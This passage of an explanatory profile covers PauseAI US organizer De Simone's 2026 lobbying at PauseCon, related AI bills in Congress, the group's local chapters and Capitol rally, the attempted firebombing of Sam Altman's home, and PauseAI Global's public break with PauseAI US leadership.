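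This is much less than a pause, because a company could keep training more powerful models as long as it cooperated with the program. The bill also covers only systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so by Kaplan's account it would not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026. Some people at PauseCon thought the bill was solid transparency regulation, while others called it a messaging bill, meaning one that lawmakers introduce mainly to show where they stand.

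### A meeting on Capitol Hill

De Simone's last meeting on the Tuesday was at the office of Veronica Escobar, a Democratic representative from El Paso. He was going on behalf of a constituent who couldn't attend, and over lunch the MIRI attendee offered to join him. They agreed that the attendee would explain the danger from AI and De Simone would handle the policy. The attendee also showed him a graphic of statements on AI risk from both parties. De Simone was excited by it and wished he'd had it when he was making the volunteers' binders, so they printed a copy.

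They were supposed to meet with Escobar, but a vote held her up and she came in only to say hello, so they made their case to her staff. It may have been the attendee's favorite meeting of the trip. Working in pairs let each person talk about what they knew best. But the one person who could vote in El Paso was absent, so the meeting was closer to direct lobbying than to the constituent lobbying the conference was meant to teach. The attendee doesn't mention any commitment from the office.

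In other meetings, one staffer asked how soon superintelligence might arrive, and another asked whether PauseAI US worked with the AI companies, which it doesn't. Some New Jersey volunteers came away with a possible lead on at least two more offices. The attendee, who wanted the meetings to work, thought they had made progress but found the meetings hard to judge, because it is a staffer's job to be polite and make people feel heard.

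### "Treaty" or "multilateral agreement"?

Connor Leahy, who leads ControlAI's work in the US, disagreed with PauseAI US over the word "treaty" when he spoke as a guest at PauseCon. He advised volunteers to say "multilateral agreement" instead, because a treaty is a particular legal instrument that needs the Senate's approval. The MIRI attendee later told De Simone that this was good advice for a think-tank expert in a formal meeting but not necessarily for a worried constituent, and that "treaty" is short enough to fit on a sign.

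A president can make some international agreements without the Senate's approval, so insisting on a treaty could rule out an easier route. Advocates of a treaty usually argue that it binds later presidents more firmly, but the US has left ratified treaties too, including the missile treaty that De Simone cites as a precedent. Leahy's wording is safer with a staffer who knows the law. For a volunteer, the difference probably matters less than making clear that China would have to stop as well. Leahy told the volunteers about a staffer who had asked whether his side were "the idiots who want China to win". Leahy replied that a unilateral pause would obviously be dumb and that the US should negotiate as it had in the Cold War, which apparently made the staffer stop and think.

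### What has happened in Congress since?

Two days after PauseCon ended, members of a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and talked about their fears. There is no known connection between the lobbying and the roundtable. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, also mentions concerns about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots and people using AI to make pornographic images of others, which were not among PauseCon's requests.

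Cosponsors of the Evaluation Act are a better measure, because Congress records who joins a bill and when. Blackburn joined on March 19, more than three weeks before the conference. As of June, Legisletter's *S. 2938* listed cosponsors from only Connecticut and Tennessee, the home states of Blumenthal and Blackburn. The volunteers' visits apparently brought the bill no new cosponsors in the first two months or so after PauseCon. But only senators can cosponsor a Senate bill, many of the meetings were with House offices, and cosponsorship was the third request on the list.

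The bill got more attention in September. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote. Their letter cited recent incidents in which swarms of AI agents had hacked public websites. Solender linked the wider burst of activity in Congress to warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before its recess, which lasted until after the election. By mid-September, almost a year after its introduction, the bill had still not received a vote.

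Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill much closer to what De Simone wants. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would have to submit plans before developing such systems and get approval before releasing them. The new department would also have to work with the State Department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence. In Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar compared this to nuclear non-proliferation, a precedent De Simone had used with congressional offices in 2024.

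The resemblance doesn't show that PauseAI US influenced the bill, since the comparison is common and ControlAI had been making a similar case to Congress for more than a year. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that employees of AI companies had endorsed the bill, that it included penalties of up to 20 years in prison, and that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress.

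The bill also differs from De Simone's plan in that it would stop American companies first and seek agreements with other countries afterwards. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a mandatory pause without an international deal. Leahy told the volunteers at PauseCon something similar. De Simone doesn't appear to have said publicly whether he would accept a pause that began in the US alone.

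## How does he build local groups and protests, and what has strained them?

Winning over a congressional office can take weeks of repeated contact from a constituent, and PauseAI US looks for these constituents through its local groups. In the April 2025 recruitment post, which listed De Simone as the contact for questions, it sought unpaid leaders who could give 5 to 10 hours a week. They would hold public events on AI risk and lobby federal and state officials, partly through meetings in the district. They would also get to know local activists and news outlets, and work with the national organization on particular policies.

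The post called for knowledge of AI governance but was open to anyone from an undergraduate with a few months of campus organizing to a campaigner with decades of experience. Students could instead apply for a volunteer summer internship with similar duties, regular workshops and dates that fitted the academic calendar. The work takes ten hours a week, so leaders are probably harder to find than supporters.

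The national staff choose some of the causes. De Simone timed his letter-writing workshops to particular events, according to PauseAI US. In one campaign, supporters emailed and called California legislators during the hearings on SB 1047, a state AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The group also worked with representatives of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose main concern about AI was digital identity, and tried to add extinction risk to the union's campaigns.

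At the time of PauseCon DC in April 2026, PauseAI US had about 30 local groups and wanted about 75 by the end of the year. The highest count it has published, on its undated donation page, is more than 50. If that figure is newer than the conference, the network has grown by at least two-thirds but may still be well short of the goal. The count also doesn't show how active the groups are, since a group could be a busy chapter or one leader with a mailing list.

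### What local organizers do

Organizers came to PauseCon from Boise and Anchorage as well as New York and California, and several gave presentations on what had worked. One had talked to people waiting in line at a music festival, and others in the audience immediately planned to copy the idea. Another had set up a table with a petition. People saw "AI" on the banner and came over to ask whether the group was for or against it. When the organizer answered "pro-human" or "anti-AI", many signed at once.

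The petition story shows that people who dislike AI are easy to find, but a signature collected this way is weak evidence of support for a treaty. Someone may sign because of lost jobs or a nearby data center and have no opinion about superintelligence. One PauseCon speaker compared public anger to an avalanche, which organizers can't fully control but can partly aim. PauseAI Global worries more about where that anger might go. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, it says one of the strongest objections to its own work is that a mass movement could drift or turn against AI in general, and it claims to have designed its structure to prevent this.

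A newer American group, Humans in Control, relies more on paid organizers. It uses the "snowflake" model, in which staff recruit and train volunteer leaders, who then recruit and lead their own teams. In its 2025 post, PauseAI US promised regular training only to the interns, though PauseCon later offered some to everyone who came. Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026, and Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as executive director in August. The group also wants a verifiable international agreement in the long run, but is focusing first on the 2028 presidential primaries, when candidates will still be forming their positions on AI.

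Humans in Control says it is too early to tell whether its volunteers will stay and build teams that can run without close direction from staff. PauseAI US, with a staff of about three, has the same problem. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) says grassroots advocacy is arguably the most underfunded part of AI safety, given its urgency. Gates founded one of these groups and is not a neutral judge, but their small staffs are consistent with the claim.

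### The rally at the Capitol

PauseAI US held its rally on April 13, 2026, so that volunteers could attend on the same day as their meetings with Congress. The group announced it for 4 to 6 p.m. on the Capitol's West Front lawn, with a police permit, and promised it would be "peaceful, lawful, and respectful". Anthony Fleming, who runs the Washington chapter, organized it. De Simone, one of many speakers, said close to 100 people attended.

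The announcement and De Simone's speech had slightly different emphases. In the announcement, PauseAI US wrote that the US "must lead the way on regulations" to ban unsafe superhuman AI, whereas De Simone called for a deal with China. The two demands are compatible, and PauseAI US also cited past cooperation between rivals on chemical weapons and the ozone layer, but a reader could easily take the announcement as a call for America to go first.

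PauseAI US says protests can attract reporters and answer people who ask why nobody is in the streets if AI companies are doing something so dangerous. The group also expects the sight of visibly alarmed people to make the danger feel real, which should shift the Overton window for the public over time and lead politicians to follow.

PauseAI Global emphasizes protest as a way to show politicians that voters care about the issue. It borrows from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that movements gain political weight by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI Global at a conference in Brussels that she agreed with it but wanted to see more public support.

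By Tilly's measures, the Capitol rally was stronger on commitment than on numbers. Some participants had traveled across the country and also lobbied Congress, but the rally was smaller than PauseAI Global's London protest, which had drawn 300 people. The MIRI attendee had never been to a protest and thought this one was well run. A few passers-by stopped to talk, but the attendee saw little other interest from outsiders and suspected that people in Washington see too many protests to pay much attention. The rally seemed to have more effect on the participants, who came away feeling more like part of a movement. That could matter a lot to De Simone, who needs them to keep calling and visiting offices after they go home.

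He doesn't appear to have had a public role in any large protest since. The biggest later event may have been a national walkout on October 20. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered that day's rally outside OpenAI's headquarters, part of a nationwide protest for a freeze on rapid AI development and more regulation from Congress. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partner organizations, including National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement and Humans in Control. This coalition was much broader than PauseAI US and made a similar demand. PauseAI US isn't listed as a partner, though its members may have joined in.

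### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Two days after the rally, *Fortune* illustrated an article about an attempted firebombing with a photograph of Elmore at a demonstration on Capitol Hill, apparently the same rally.

On April 10, three days before the rally, someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect, a 20-year-old man, also allegedly tried to break the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Goldman reported that he had joined PauseAI's Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "close to midnight" and time to act. According to PauseAI, none of the messages explicitly called for violence.

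PauseAI and a separate group, Stop AI, both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. In *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, PauseAI's international organization wrote that violence would not solve the problem of the race to build more powerful AI. It promised to act respectfully and in good faith.

Elmore heard about the attack when she landed in Washington for the conference. She told Goldman that the Discord server was public and global, that PauseAI US organizes through different channels, and that the suspect had gone no further in the process for new volunteers. She said the organization vets volunteers and controls its messaging closely to avoid any association with extreme views. PauseAI lets anyone join the server as part of a policy of openness, so posting there is weak evidence of a connection to the organization. However,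 vetting volunteers does not screen out people who only want to talk.

PauseAI US had enforced its rules before. Elmore said she expelled the two men who went on to found Stop AI in 2024 because they wanted to use illegal civil disobedience. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that one of the two had threatened to murder people at its offices. Stop AI says it is nonviolent and removed both founders that year. Expelling the two men protected PauseAI US from responsibility for their later actions, but the group had no control over what they did.

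Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, thinks the movement bears some responsibility anyway. She accepts that Elmore never advocates violence, but argues that young, anxious people looking for a purpose can become radicalized when prominent figures keep telling them that extinction is imminent, even if nobody tells them to attack anyone. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against conflating groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force. He also thinks it is dangerous to dismiss peaceful critics. In his account, the Luddites, 19th-century English textile workers, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about new machinery.

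Weiss-Blatt and Lubrano could both be right. Fear of extinction might push a very small number of people toward violence, while lawful campaigns give many more something useful to do about it. One suspect's messages can't show which effect is larger. He could also have heard the same warnings almost anywhere, since the heads of the leading AI companies have given them too.

Weiss-Blatt's criticism applies to De Simone as much as to Elmore, because De Simone told the crowd at the Capitol that AI companies were building a doomsday device. The published text of his speech doesn't mention the attack or reject violence. He did direct the audience's anger toward a lawful demand, that the government negotiate a treaty, and PauseAI US had told volunteers at the conference to be nonviolent and follow the law. Still, he was speaking three days after a firebombing and could easily have added a sentence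 on the subject.

### The break with PauseAI Global

Around the end of August 2026, PauseAI Global's chief executive emailed supporters that the organization "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". PauseAI lists Maxime Fournes as its chief executive.

PauseAI Global said it objected to attacks on people's character, and that activists should condemn harmful actions without treating the people responsible as the problem. It argued that such attacks conflict with nonviolence and alienate people the movement is trying to bring into talks. It also said it looked forward to working with supporters in the US, so the break was with the leaders of PauseAI US and not its volunteers. PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* already prohibited name-calling and singling out individuals for ridicule.

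PauseAI Global had already been distancing itself from PauseAI US. It once presented PauseAI US as one of the national organizations running their own campaigns while it coordinated globally. In its later funding appeal, it described PauseAI US as a distinct entity with a different leadership and approach. A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* doubted that the public saw the groups as separate, and thought that what either did would reflect on the other. There is some anecdotal support for this, as one person who had considered joining PauseAI's British branch hesitated because they assumed the whole movement endorsed Elmore's approach.

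Money may have been another reason for the break. PauseAI Global had said its funds would last only until October 2026, and some people online speculated that the break was motivated by a concern that its association with PauseAI US was putting off donors. The email gave ethical and strategic reasons.

It is unclear whether Elmore has answered the email directly, but she has defended confrontation elsewhere. She argues that this is an emergency, that people find polite criticism too easy to ignore, and that an angry confrontation can be the first step toward changing someone's mind. She also thinks calling people out brings in donations and recruits. She considers it wrong to work for the AI companies or defend them, and has written that if a disaster made the danger obvious, those responsible should face something like the Nuremberg trials. Her quarrel with former allies began before the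 break. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she wrote that she had been a leader in effective altruism for a decade but no longer considered herself part of it, and that forum moderators had reprimanded her for being upset with people there whom she saw as part of the problem.

Several commenters who disliked Elmore's manner still rejected PauseAI Global's rule. They argued that whether the head of an AI company will keep a promise depends partly on their character, so a campaign for binding limits has good reason to raise it. They also thought it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as a kind of violence. People disagreed about the trials too. Some saw a court as the lawful alternative to violence, while others objected that "Nuremberg" brings to mind executions and crimes defined after the fact.

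PauseAI Global has a better case on practical grounds. When an organization judges someone's character, its followers may repeat the judgment without any way to check it. Researchers inside AI companies are also less likely to help campaigners who denounce them personally. Elmore's defenders say that harsh public judgments make it easier for others to voice milder ones, which is the Overton window argument again. Neither side offers much evidence. One skeptic pointed out that abrasive moral condemnation doesn't seem to have worked well for animal advocates.

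The complaints are about Elmore's conduct, not De Simone's. The word "leadership" could include De Simone, who is organizing director, but nobody appears to have publicly accused him of similar attacks, and he doesn't seem to have commented on the break. In his Capitol speech he called the claim that superintelligence is inevitable "a coward's retort", but he named no individual opponents.

The break could still make De Simone's job harder, because he recruits volunteers under the same name as an organization that has publicly rejected his employer's leadership. The supporter who posted the email online thought the situation was confusing for volunteers and newcomers, the people he most needs to reach.
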